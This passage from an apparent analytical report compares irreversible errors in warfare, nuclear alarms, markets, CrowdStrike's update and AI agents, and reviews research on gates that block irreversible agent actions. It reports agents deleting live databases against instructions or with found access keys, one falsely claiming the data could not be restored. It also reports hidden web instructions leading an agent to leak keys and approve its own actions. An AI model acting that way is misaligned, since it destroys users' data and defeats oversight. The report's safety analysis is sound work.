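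American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month, by O'Connor's count, an average of a little over 400 a day after the first day. Steven Feldstein, a former US official who spoke to O'Connor, thinks this pace leaves operators too little time to review intelligence and makes mistakes inevitable. But the pace on the day does not fully explain this mistake. Kaine (2026), a US senator, wrote in a letter to the defence secretary that the school was on preselected lists of verified targets. Even if one team needed a week to check 1,000 targets, it could have done so before the war. For fixed buildings, a gate need not slow the attack if planners check early and again shortly before firing. A missile launcher that moves every few hours would still need a check on the day.

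AI's contribution is less clear. Palantir's Maven Smart System combines data from more than 150 sources for American planners. Kalinin reports that some staff at Central Command expected it to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence by itself. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the source data and that nothing shows its software caused the strike. An article in Lawfare blames the process for selecting targets rather than the use of AI. The two explanations could both be true, since people who expect software to find an error have less reason to look for it themselves. Central Command had also cut its team for reducing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody from the team had checked the site.

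Most of these details come from unnamed officials. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November 2026, and the head of Central Command has said only that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

Commanders could not undo the deaths, but they could check other targets for the same fault. A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit. Yet Cohen's sources said Central Command let only a handful of officers see what investigators learned while strikes continued, and that by early July nobody had ordered the usual full review of the intelligence. A US official disputed this criticism and said an independent investigation had been meant to replace the review.

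Central Command, the Pentagon and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). The system can now reassess the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, but it still can't correct the official databases, so a person has to act on what it flags.

### Fast and slow, reversible and irreversible

The table sorts the cases by how long people had to find the error and by the most serious step they took. It adds the Chinese ship incident and another mistaken air strike. According to TRT World, flawed intelligence led American forces to bomb the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, killing three Chinese citizens.

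| Time to find the error | Only reversible steps taken | Irreversible step taken |
|---|---|---|
| Fast (minutes or less) | NORAD, 1979; NORAD, 1980; Petrov, 1983; Norwegian rocket, 1995 | USS Vincennes, 1988; Patriot losses, 2003; Flight 752, 2020 |
| Slow (hours to years) | Chinese ship, 2026 | Chinese embassy in Belgrade, 1999; Minab school, 2026 |

The columns show only what people did. Leaders could have launched missiles in response to any of the four nuclear alarms, which would have moved that case to the right-hand column. The false alarms are therefore better evidence that checks can work than that reversible actions are safe.

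Decision time does not distinguish the false alarms from the mistaken shoot-downs either. Officers took about as long to cancel the June 1980 alert as the captain of the Vincennes took to decide to fire. But the captain thought a fighter was about to attack his ship, while American commanders knew that their submarines could retaliate even after a real attack. NORAD officers could compare data from several kinds of sensor and had no authority to launch nuclear missiles, whereas the air-defence crews had fewer ways to check a warning and controlled the weapons themselves.

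In the slow cases, extra time did not help when nobody used it to check the information. The Chinese embassy had moved to a new building three years before the bombing, but American databases had not recorded the move. An intelligence officer doubted that the building was the right target, but the strike went ahead. Someone also had the correct information about the Minab school and the Norwegian rocket, but in all three cases it did not reach the people who needed it.

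The cases are a biased sample. The public hears about mistaken shoot-downs because people die in them, while a crew that almost fires on an airliner may never tell anyone. Nuclear false alarms have the opposite bias, because people can study them only if they did not lead to a war that destroyed the records and killed those who would have studied them. Even without that bias, four good outcomes would be weak evidence about the odds. If each alarm had a 16 per cent chance of leading to a launch, all four would still end harmlessly about half the time.

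The records are also uneven. Congress investigated the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980, but public accounts of the 1983 and 1995 alarms rest largely on interviews and a few officials' recollections. Much less is public about false alarms in China, India or Pakistan. The cases differ in weapons, opponents and political circumstances as well as in reversibility, and there are too few of them to isolate the effect of any one factor.

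### Why the shoot-downs did not lead to wider war

The Vincennes and flight 752 shoot-downs show that an irreversible mistake does not necessarily lead to general war, even during a confrontation. Iran had little ability to retaliate in July 1988 because eight years of war with Iraq had exhausted it and the US Navy had sunk or crippled several of its vessels in April. Many Iranian leaders believed the Americans had shot down the airliner on purpose. Two weeks after the shoot-down, Iran accepted a ceasefire with Iraq, and some historians think fear of a wider American war contributed to the decision.

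The balance of power seems to have influenced Iran's response more than its belief that the attack was deliberate, which should have made retaliation more likely. Compensation cannot explain Iran's restraint in 1988, because the United States did not agree to pay the victims' families $61.8 million until 1996. Iran may not have been entirely restrained. Some investigators suspected it of ordering the bombing of an American airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, in December 1988, although a court convicted a Libyan intelligence officer and Libya later accepted responsibility.

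Flight 752 was different because Iran's opponent suffered no direct loss. Most of the people on board were Iranian or had family ties to Iran, and the plane belonged to a Ukrainian airline. Neither Ukraine nor Canada, which lost dozens of citizens, wanted to fight Iran. The United States and Iran were also already stepping back from their confrontation, and President Trump said on the day of the crash that Iran appeared to be standing down. If the missiles had hit an American military aircraft, the same error could have had very different consequences. The Patriot losses carried even less risk of escalation because the victims were allies of the crews that fired.

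The Belgrade bombing is a harder test, because China had nuclear weapons and many Chinese people believed that the attack was deliberate. Crowds attacked the American embassy in Beijing, and China suspended military contacts. The United States apologised and paid $4.5 million to the victims and their families and $28 million for the damage to the Chinese embassy. The governments were able to settle the dispute even though nothing could undo the deaths. Compensation can therefore limit escalation after an irreversible action, if the opponent has time to consider it and prefers to settle.

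We cannot tell whether the error at Minab caused escalation, because the United States and Iran were already at war when the missiles landed, and Iran would have retaliated for the other strikes anyway.

### How nuclear forces slow the last step

Governments with nuclear weapons have long made some preparations quickly while putting stricter checks on the final decision. Under a procedure the US Air Force adopted in the late 1950s, bombers could take off on warning and fly towards the Soviet Union, but their crews had to turn back at a set point unless they received a coded order to continue. The flight took hours, which gave commanders time to investigate an alarm.

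This gate was safest when communications failed, because bombers that received no order would come home. The launcher crew in Tehran was also supposed to hold fire without an order, but that depended entirely on the operator obeying the rule.

Recall can also depend on improvisation. Scott Sagan's history of nuclear accidents, *The Limits of Safety* (1993), describes a false alarm during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. A guard in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure, probably a bear, that was climbing a fence, and set off an intruder alarm. Because of a wiring fault at an airfield in Wisconsin, nuclear-armed fighters there were ordered to take off. The pilots were on the runway when an officer drove towards them, flashing his headlights to stop them.

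Bomber recall had two other weaknesses. In April 1958 Soviet diplomats pointed out that if both countries sent bombers towards each other after false alarms, each would see the other's planes and conclude that the attack was real. Commanders could recall the planes, but not necessarily before the opponent responded. Keeping armed bombers in the air also led to accidents. A B-52 collided with a refuelling plane over Spain in 1966, killing seven airmen, and two of its hydrogen bombs scattered plutonium near the village of Palomares. Another B-52 crashed in Greenland in 1968. The Air Force then stopped these flights, and in 1991 it took its bombers off daily alert.

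Missiles cannot turn back after launch, so the checks have to come before it. The two-person rule forbids anyone from being alone with a nuclear weapon or launching one alone. In an American missile bunker, two officers must turn their keys at the same time, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. Officers in a second bunker normally have to do the same before the missiles launch.

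These rules mainly stop unauthorised launches. The officers check codes to confirm that an order is genuine, but they don't review the evidence behind it. In the United States, a president who believes a false warning can order a launch without anyone else's approval.

In *Single points of failure in military AI command*, Torges (2026) distinguishes three kinds of safeguard: verifying that orders are genuine, limiting how much of the force any one person or computer controls, and checking the orders that come from the top. He argues that commanders have good reasons to adopt the first two, which protect their control, but often resist the third because it constrains them. He also worries that replacing officers and soldiers with obedient software would remove the people who can now question or refuse a reckless order. Two programs running the same model would be a poor substitute for two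 people if both programs accepted the same false order.

### Destroying a missile after launch

In 1990 the physicist Sherman Frankel proposed that missiles should carry a device to destroy them in flight after an accidental or unauthorised launch. Test missiles already carried such devices so that range officers could blow them up if they went off course. On an armed missile, a coded radio signal would trigger the device, making it possible to correct a mistake after launch, when it is normally too late.

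The time officers had to send the signal would depend on where engineers put the device. A land-based missile's main engines burn for about three minutes, and the missile then begins to release its warheads. A device on the rocket alone would be of little use after that, and officers who took as long as those in June 1980 would probably send the signal too late. If every warhead had its own receiver, officers could have most of the half-hour flight to send it, but each receiver would have to survive the flight and recognise the signal.

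The main objection is that an enemy might steal the codes, or find a flaw in the receivers, and use them to destroy a country's missiles during a retaliatory strike. Supporters can answer that governments already trust codes to prevent unauthorised launches. But a stolen launch code affects only the weapons that an intruder's order can reach, while a flaw in the destruct system might disable a whole force. Leaders who suspected that the system had been compromised, even without good reason, could think they had to strike first.

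Suppose the chance of an accidental launch is one in 1,000 each year, the device works nine times in ten, and a nuclear war would do 100 times as much harm as one stray missile. The device is then worth having only if it raises the annual chance of war by less than nine in a million. If a single stray missile would itself start a nuclear war, the limit rises to nine in 10,000. The device is therefore most valuable where an accidental launch is most likely to lead to retaliation.

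The device would help much less if a government had deliberately launched many missiles on a false warning. The opponent would detect the launch and might fire its own missiles before the signal destroyed the incoming ones. Some critics also fear that leaders would launch more readily if they thought they could change their minds.

In March 2022, India accidentally launched a BrahMos cruise missile during maintenance, and it crashed in Pakistan a few minutes later. Nobody died, and the accident did not lead to retaliation or escalation, even though the two countries are nuclear-armed rivals and India took two days to admit the mistake publicly. But the missile carried no warhead, and the countries were not in a crisis.

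The ability to stop a missile is useful only if someone discovers the mistake in time. Newer Tomahawks can accept a different target in flight. Even if the ones fired at Minab could have done so, the people controlling them would have had no reason to redirect them, because they thought the missiles were aimed at a military base.

### Pledges of human control

In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The American promise covers more than this agreement, because "informing" a decision includes the warnings and intelligence that reach the president.

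Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November 2026. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Catherine Thorbecke, December 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and that China's account called for AI to always remain under human control. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement, according to *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (Voice of America, November 2026).

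Such pledges match the design rule because they keep a check on the most irreversible decision and let governments automate much of what comes before it. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) calls the principle necessary but insufficient, since governments have not agreed on definitions, rules or ways to hold each other to account. The cases also suggest that it is insufficient. People ordered the strike on Minab and prepared to board the Chinese ship, so both operations would have satisfied a promise to keep humans involved. Keating makes the same point about the ship.

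A pledge to require human approval for a launch would be more useful if it stated what evidence the person must see, how long they must have to examine it, and what happens if nobody answers. In 1979 and 1983, people kept false alarms from escalating by checking the warning against something other than the system that produced it. If AI combined satellite, radar and intelligence reports into a single assessment, the person approving a launch might lose the chance to make that check.

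The Arms Control Association also proposes technical talks on automated "firebreaks", controls that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. These controls would be built into software and would be hard for an opponent to verify. Its other proposals include moving away from plans for prompt nuclear retaliation. This would give leaders more time to correct a mistake than firebreaks would, because they could wait to find out whether an alarm was false.

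## Markets, software updates and AI agents that act faster than people

Fast mistakes in trading and software are far more common than cases of armed forces shooting at the wrong target, and they are better recorded. Investigators can reconstruct a stock exchange disruption trade by trade, and companies often publish how long they took to find a fault and repair the damage.

### Five seconds without trading

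US share prices were already falling on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, partly because investors were worried about Greek debt. At 2:32 p.m. an investment company started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are futures contracts that follow the S&P 500 index of large American companies. In a joint report that September, two US regulators found that the program set its pace by the volume of trading, regardless of price. High-frequency trading firms, whose software buys and sells within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and then passed them back and forth among themselves, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster.

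In *Testimony Concerning the Severe Market Disruption on May 6, 2010*, Schapiro (2010) told Congress that the Dow Jones share index fell 573 points in about five minutes and then regained 543 in a minute and a half. Mary Schapiro chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share trading, at the time. People still disagree about what caused this "flash crash". The futures exchange disputed that one large order could explain it, and a British trader later pleaded guilty to manipulating the same market with orders he never meant to execute.

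At 2:45:28 p.m., the exchange's software detected that the next trades would move the price of E-minis too far, and it stopped matching buyers with sellers for five seconds. Traders could still place and cancel orders. When matching resumed, the futures stopped falling and soon began to recover. CME Group, which owns the exchange, credits the pause for this and points out that shares, which had no such mechanism, kept falling after the futures steadied.

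Nobody could check in five seconds whether the selling made sense. If the pause helped, it did so by giving buyers' software time to send new orders while sellers could not push the price lower. By contrast, the false missile alarms ended because officers used the time they had to look at evidence.

CME Group has an obvious interest in this account, and nobody can know whether the futures would have recovered anyway. The pause also did little for individual shares, many of which hit their lowest prices in the next few minutes. The New York Stock Exchange had a "speed bump" that switched a share from automatic trading to a slower auction if its price moved too far. Other exchanges kept trading the same shares at full speed, so some orders went there. Schapiro reported that some people thought the speed bump had driven buyers out of the market, while others thought it had attracted them.

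### Cancelling trades afterwards

Many investors had placed orders to sell at whatever price they could get. Once the genuine buyers had gone, these orders were matched with placeholder bids to buy for as little as one cent, which trading firms had posted without expecting anyone to accept them. One company's shares opened above $40, traded at one cent and closed above $40.

After the market closed, officials from the exchanges agreed to cancel every trade made between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. at a price at least 60 per cent away from the last price before 2:40. The final count was 326 securities. The cancellations reversed the mistake for people who had sold at a penny.

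Trades were cancelled only if their prices fell beyond a cutoff, so an investor who sold a $40 share for $15 got it back, but one who sold for $17 didn't. Cancellation could also hurt traders who had acted on the original trade. Someone who bought at $15 and resold at $30 during the recovery had only the purchase cancelled, and so owed a share they no longer had. According to the joint report, uncertainty about which trades will stand can make firms less willing to buy in a crash, when buyers are most needed.

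The SEC therefore approved rules later in 2010 to set cancellation thresholds in advance. When a single event affected 20 or more securities, the exchanges would generally cancel only trades at least 30 per cent away from the reference price. Traders now knew roughly which trades the exchanges would cancel, but the exchanges had less freedom to help anyone whose mistake fell inside the limits.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

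Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the firm's error on 1 August 2012 to a technician who had copied new software to only seven of eight servers. The eighth still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused the switch that had once turned this function on.

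When customers' orders reached the eighth server, the old function split each one into smaller orders, as it was meant to. But it kept sending them after the customer's order was complete, because in 2005 Knight had moved the counter that tracked completion and had not retested the function. Knight made four million trades from 212 customer orders in 45 minutes, or about 1,500 a second. A clerk making the same mistake by hand, at one order every ten seconds, would have sent 270 orders in that time.

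Knight had several chances to stop. From 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 emails naming the old function. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. It had also set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but had not connected the limit to anything that could halt trading. The firm ended with about $3.5 billion of shares it had bought by mistake and $3.15 billion it had sold by mistake. At the average pace of these trades, it would have passed the limit in less than a second.

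Its attempt to correct the fault made things worse. Staff removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old function on those too. The formula for lasting errors accounts for whether a correction comes in time, but not for whether the correction is itself a mistake. Staff are likely to make such mistakes when they have only seconds or minutes to diagnose a fault in a live system.

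Knight wanted to cancel many of the trades, according to Better Markets' *Please Tell the Regulators* (2012), which cites The Wall Street Journal. The New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six securities. One was Wizzard Software, whose shares had closed at $3.50 the day before and rose above $14. The exchange cancelled Wizzard trades at or above $4.68, according to Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital Trading Malfunction Spooks Trading On New York Stock Exchange*. Trades in Abercrombie & Fitch, which had risen 9 per cent, and Harley-Davidson, which had fallen 12 per cent, stood because those moves were well short of the threshold for cancellation.

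Schapiro defended this decision in remarks reported by Financial Planning's *Schapiro*, saying there was no good reason to spread the losses from Knight's technology mistakes across the market. The people who had traded with Knight had done nothing wrong, and many would have used the money or the shares by the time anyone could cancel the trades. A firm that expects its mistaken trades to be canceled also has less reason to test its software.

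Knight could still sell what it had bought and buy back what it had sold, but at worse prices, which cost it about $460 million. Its shareholders lost about 70 per cent of their equity. A group of investors put in $400 million in return for stock convertible into 73 per cent of the company, according to Associated Press' *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss* (2012). Knight also paid $12 million to settle the SEC's charges (SEC, 2013).

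The case supports the claim that speed adds risk by multiplying lasting errors. The SEC wrote that speed "can turn an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event". But the case also poses a problem for the design rule. Each of the four million trades was small and routine, so a gate that checked them one at a time would have let them all through. A limit on the total would have caught the error almost immediately.

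### Whether price bands work

Exchanges began testing automatic halts for individual shares in June 2010. If a share moved 10 per cent within five minutes, trading in it stopped for five minutes. Schapiro said in a statement, included in CMS's *SEC* (2012), that these halts had helped to limit the damage from Knight's error. But they did not apply during the first 15 minutes of the trading day, a third of the time Knight's software was out of control. The SEC later counted 37 shares that still moved by more than 10 per cent.

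In 2013 the exchanges began replacing these halts with price bands, under a system called limit up–limit down. Shares cannot trade outside their bands, which for most large companies lie 5 per cent above and below the average price of the previous five minutes. If the best available offers stay at the edge of a band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes. The exchanges have far fewer trades to cancel than they did under the older halts, because the bands prevent bad trades instead of responding to them afterwards.

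The bands had their hardest early test on 24 August 2015, when fears about the Chinese economy sent prices down sharply at the opening. Exchanges halted trading 1,278 times in 471 securities. Most of these were exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares and trade like shares. Specialist traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its basket by buying one and selling the other. They could not do this safely while some of the shares or funds were halted, and some funds fell much further than the shares they owned. The exchanges later changed how they reopen trading after a halt.

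China's experience was worse. On 4 January 2016 its regulator introduced a rule that stopped all share trading for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent fall and for the rest of the day after a 7 per cent fall. Prices hit both limits on the first day and again on 7 January, when the market closed within half an hour of opening. The regulator then suspended the rule. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Hui Chen and colleagues (2024) suggest that investors who expect trading to stop try to sell before it does, which pushes the price towards the limit. Their model covers market-wide halts, and the effect may be weaker for a five-minute pause in one share.

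News can also trigger a halt when there has been no error. CME Group's newer pause for futures lasts a few seconds, according to its *Velocity Logic*. Interactive Brokers reports that it was triggered several times on 9 April 2025, after the US government announced a pause in new tariffs. Prices were moving quickly that day for a good reason, but a delay of a few seconds did traders little harm. A check that does so little harm when it is wrong can be useful even if it is often wrong.

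Price bands almost certainly prevent trades at absurd prices, because they forbid such trades. The evidence that they calm a market is weaker, because nobody can observe how the same day would have gone without the halt. Any calming effect also seems to depend on whether connected markets halt together.

### A file withdrawn in 78 minutes

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to computers running its Falcon software, which looks for signs of hacking. Windows machines that loaded the file crashed. CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Computers that connected after that were unaffected.

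Withdrawing the file did not repair the machines that had already crashed. Many crashed again at each restart, before they could download the correction. *CrowdStrike failure* describes a far longer list of steps for these machines, including manual reboots. Often a technician had to start the computer in a special mode and delete the file by hand, and if the disk was encrypted, someone first had to find its recovery key.

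Microsoft estimated that the fault had affected 8.5 million machines. If each had taken a person 15 minutes to repair, the work would have taken more than two million hours, or a year's work for over a thousand people. That figure is probably too high, because some machines recovered by themselves or with remote help. CrowdStrike reported ten days later that about 99 per cent of the affected sensors were working again. In the meantime, airlines had cancelled thousands of flights, and repairing the machines could not restore the days passengers had lost.

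CrowdStrike took more precautions with changes to the Falcon program itself, which it considered the riskier kind of update. It tested them on its own computers, then released them to early adopters and finally to everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. The faulty file was a different kind of update, containing data on what the program should look for. CrowdStrike relied on an automatic check for these files, but a bug in the check let the faulty one through, and it went to all customers at once.

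The same thing could happen to a list of irreversible military actions. Whoever writes the list decides which actions can skip the slower checks, and a mistake may go unnoticed while the fast actions happen to work. CrowdStrike had released four similar files that spring without trouble, which was one reason it trusted the next two.

CrowdStrike afterwards planned to release such files in stages. If it had first sent this one to 1 per cent of the affected machines and watched for ten minutes before continuing, about 85,000 computers would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. Staged release doesn't require anyone to know in advance which updates are dangerous, so it is more robust than a check that relies on a correct list of them.

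CrowdStrike's case is the closest of these civilian cases to conflict, because the company has opponents. It sends out data files quickly so that customers can recognise new attacks before hackers use them widely, and every hour of testing delays that protection. Criminals also exploited the repair work by setting up websites offering fake fixes.

### How often AI agents do something permanent

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose actions and carries them out with tools, for example by running code or sending email. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (individual uses of a tool) from customers who build on the company's Claude models. Only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Eighty per cent came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such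 as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval, and 73 per cent seemed to have a person involved in some way.

If these figures are right, a gate on irreversible actions would stop an agent about once in every 125 calls, which is close to the share in the earlier example of a fast machine. The design rule therefore suits this kind of work much better than it suits bombing, since almost every strike on the first day of the air war against Iran was irreversible.

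However, an agent may make hundreds of calls in one task. If irreversible calls were spread evenly, a task with 100 calls would have a 55 per cent chance of including at least one. They are probably spread unevenly, since an agent that sends customer emails will make them repeatedly, while one that edits code may never make any. Some users would then face constant interruptions and others almost none.

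Anthropic also studied how people supervise Claude Code, its agent for programmers. By default, users approve each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for users with around ten sessions. A turn is the work the agent does between receiving an instruction and stopping.

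Anthropic interprets this as a shift in supervision from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That would be sensible for reversible work, where a late correction does little harm. But the pattern could also arise because experienced users take on harder tasks that need more correction, as the company acknowledges, or because an agent that doesn't stop for approval gives its user more to interrupt. People who reached 750 sessions within a few months of signing up are also unusually keen, so ordinary users may not change in the same way.

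Claude Code also stopped on its own to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. This helps only when the agent is unsure, so it doesn't prevent mistakes the agent makes confidently.

The study is also limited because Claude itself classified the calls, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from inspecting the underlying data by hand. Irreversible calls are so rare that small classification errors could greatly change the result. If Claude wrongly labelled just 0.8 per cent of reversible calls as irreversible, those errors alone could account for the whole result. If it missed half of the irreversible calls, the true share would be 1.6 per cent. A check of its other judgements found that it often reported human involvement where there was none, so the researchers treat the figures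 for human involvement as upper limits.

Each call was also classified separately. An agent that deletes both the original data and its backup has destroyed the data, but each deletion looks reversible when judged alone because the other copy would still exist.

Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where people can test the results and usually keep earlier versions. Some of the riskiest calls were probably safety tests rather than real work. All of them came from one company's models in late 2025 and early 2026, and people have used agents much more since then. Anthropic later analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions up to April 2026 and found that users spent an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. If the share of actions that are irreversible stays constant, more use means more irreversible actions.

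### Deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was trying out an AI agent from the company Replit. He had told it to change nothing without his permission. The agent still deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. It then told Lemkin that the system could not restore the data. He tried the restore function himself, and it worked.

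The deletion was therefore reversible, but if Lemkin had believed the agent's false report, he might have started again from nothing. The time needed to correct a mistake includes the time it takes to find out that it can be corrected, and the agent that made it is a poor source for that information. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began keeping test databases separate from live ones.

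A similar failure in April 2026 also deleted the backups, so recovery depended on copies that somebody else might hold. An agent in the coding tool Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus, was doing a routine task for a start-up called PocketOS. *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) reports that the agent found an access key in the code it was reading and used it to delete the live database. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) also gives the time as nine seconds.

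In July 2026 another agent, running on Claude Opus 5, mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it. Backups restored only part of the data, according to the Russian news site SecurityLab. A gate that relies on the agent's own judgement of what is irreversible would probably not have prevented this, because an agent that mistakes live data for test data will also treat deleting it as harmless.

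A less certain report, TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*, describes a developer's claim about Claude Code. At that rate, a user who stopped the agent after ten seconds would have lost more than 4,600 files. Anthropic found that experienced users watch and interrupt more often, but this is a weak defence against an action that takes nine seconds.

The harm can sometimes be compensated for. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and reportedly erased a finished season. If the original footage survived, editors could cut the programme again, but this would take several months' work and the show would miss its broadcast.

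No one knows how common such failures are. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents did damage without an attacker. Cyera sells security products, and its count leaves out the tasks agents completed safely. As with mistaken shoot-downs, the public mostly hears about the disasters, so the known cases make backups look less reliable than they are.

### What carries over to conflict

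Exchanges can cancel trades because both parties have accepted their rules in advance and the exchange holds the record of who owns what. A company can restore its database without anyone else's consent because it owns the data. Hostile states have no authority above them that can cancel their actions, and neither state can restore what it has destroyed on the other side.

| Remedy | Civilian example | Use between hostile states |
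|---|---|---|
| Cancel what both sides did | Flash crash trades | None, because no one has authority over both |
| Pause everyone at once | E-mini futures | Only if both agree and can verify it |
| Restore from a copy | Replit database | Each can restore its own data, but not lives or the opponent's trust |
| Cap the total number of actions | Knight's unconnected limit | Either side can adopt it alone |
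| Release software in stages | CrowdStrike's later plan | Either side can adopt it alone, at some cost in speed |

A cap is probably the most useful of these for armed forces. Software that can jam signals or block network traffic without approval could be limited to a set number of these actions per hour and need approval for any more. The cap would interrupt a runaway exchange even if each action were harmless and correctly listed as reversible. An opponent who learned the limit could try to exhaust it with decoys before a real attack, so commanders would need a quick way to raise it.

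Pauses are harder to transfer from markets to combat. During the E-mini pause, new buyers could step in because they saw a bargain. If two drone swarms stopped shooting for five seconds, no similar third party would step in. A swarm that stopped alone might not survive, whereas the New York exchange's speed bump only sent business to its competitors.

The civilian cases also provide little evidence about retaliation. The firms that traded with Knight profited at its expense and had no reason to punish it, and the programs that sold in the flash crash reacted to prices without assessing whether anyone was hostile.

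Rival states' closest equivalent to rules for erroneous trades is an advance agreement on how to handle accidents. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on how their warships and aircraft should behave when they met at sea, and their naval officers met yearly to review incidents. The officers could not undo a collision, but the meetings gave each side a regular way to tell the other that it had been a mistake.

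## Tests of systems that stop only for irreversible actions

Several research groups have designed checks for AI agents that allow harmless actions and stop irreversible ones. Their work comes closest to directly testing whether stopping only irreversible actions removes most of the risk without slowing decisions much, although their agents book flights, edit files and guard office networks rather than fire weapons.

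These systems put a gate between the agent and its tools. When the agent proposes an action, such as deleting a file, a classifier decides whether anyone could undo it. The classifier may be a fixed list, a language model or both. The software carries out reversible actions immediately, but for irreversible ones it refuses, waits for a set time or asks a person for approval. Before allowing an action, a well-designed gate also saves whatever is needed to undo it, such as a copy of the file.

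### Browsing the web and changing plans

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that browses the web, runs code and handles files for a user. Its developers label each kind of action in advance as never, always or maybe irreversible. Scrolling down a page is labelled "never", uploading a file "always", and clicking a button "maybe", since a button can open a menu or pay a bill. The software requests the user's approval for every "always" action and uses a language model to decide whether a "maybe" action needs approval.

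The researchers tried to trick the agent in 24 scenarios, including fake browser updates and web pages with hidden instructions. None of the attacks worked under the default settings. With the protections off, hidden instructions made the agent hand over private security keys and even log in to its own control page to approve its own actions, which defeats the purpose of requiring approval.

These tests don't show how much the gate contributed, because the prototype also ran in a sealed environment with a browser that held no passwords. Mozannar and colleagues report no separate measurement of how accurately the model judges the "maybe" class, and the software approved every action automatically in their benchmark runs. They also watched 12 people use the prototype for an hour each. Half thought approval was unnecessary for adding an item to a shopping cart, but several wanted to approve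 payments.

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) sort actions into four classes in *Revisable by Design*. Three match the terms reversible, compensable and irreversible, and the fourth covers actions that change nothing, such as reading a file. They argue that better planning cannot remove the consequences of an action already taken. Once an agent has emailed a client, for example, it can only send a correction, however well it plans. This follows from the definitions, so no experiment could refute it. But a good planner can still delay the email until the user has settled the details, and Zhai and colleagues recommend arranging work this way.

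The experiments tested ways to undo an agent's actions, not a gate that stops it before irreversible ones. The agent used simulated tools to plan events, arrange trips or publish reports, and the user changed the instructions just after it had done something it could not exactly reverse. One method went back only to the first action that conflicted with the new instructions, while another undid everything and started again.

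With DeepSeek-V3, going back part of the way scored 3.07 out of 5 for quality and starting again scored 3.17, a difference small enough to be chance. Going back part of the way threw away less than one completed step per run on average, compared with more than 11 for starting again. An agent that ignored the change scored 1.99, and one that knew the final instructions from the beginning scored 3.79. A record of how to undo steps is of little use to an agent that can't work out what to do next, and with Claude Haiku 4.5, going back part of the way scored no better than ignoring the change.

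### Blocking actions with no way back

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho et al., 2026) tests a stricter gate, which blocks an action unless it can find a way to reverse it. People first list, for each tool, which other tool undoes or partly makes up for its effects. When the agent proposes a change, the gate searches this list for a series of steps that would reverse it and scores the series by its weakest step. An exact reversal scores up to 1 and an irreversible step scores 0. The gate blocks any change that scores below 0.80.

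The researchers tested it on simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. The table gives average task scores, from 0 to 1, for the airline and the retailer.

| Agent | Airline, no gate | Airline, POLAR | Retailer, no gate | Retailer, POLAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| Nemotron 9B | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
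| Gemini Flash-Lite | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.17 |

Four of the six airline agents improved, by 0.11 to 0.18. The two that did best without the gate got worse, possibly because blocking changes helps weak agents, which make many wrong ones, but costs stronger agents more good changes than bad ones. At the retailer, POLAR mostly blocked returns, exchanges and cancellations, which customers may well have wanted. Across all three businesses, scores rose in only 8 of 18 combinations.

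A follow-up test with the Qwen3 8B airline agent also casts doubt on whether the gains came from knowing which actions were reversible. Kang and colleagues removed nearly all the recorded ways to undo actions, so the gate blocked almost every change. The score rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. Task scores don't measure prevented harm, and nobody checked which blocked actions would have caused harm.

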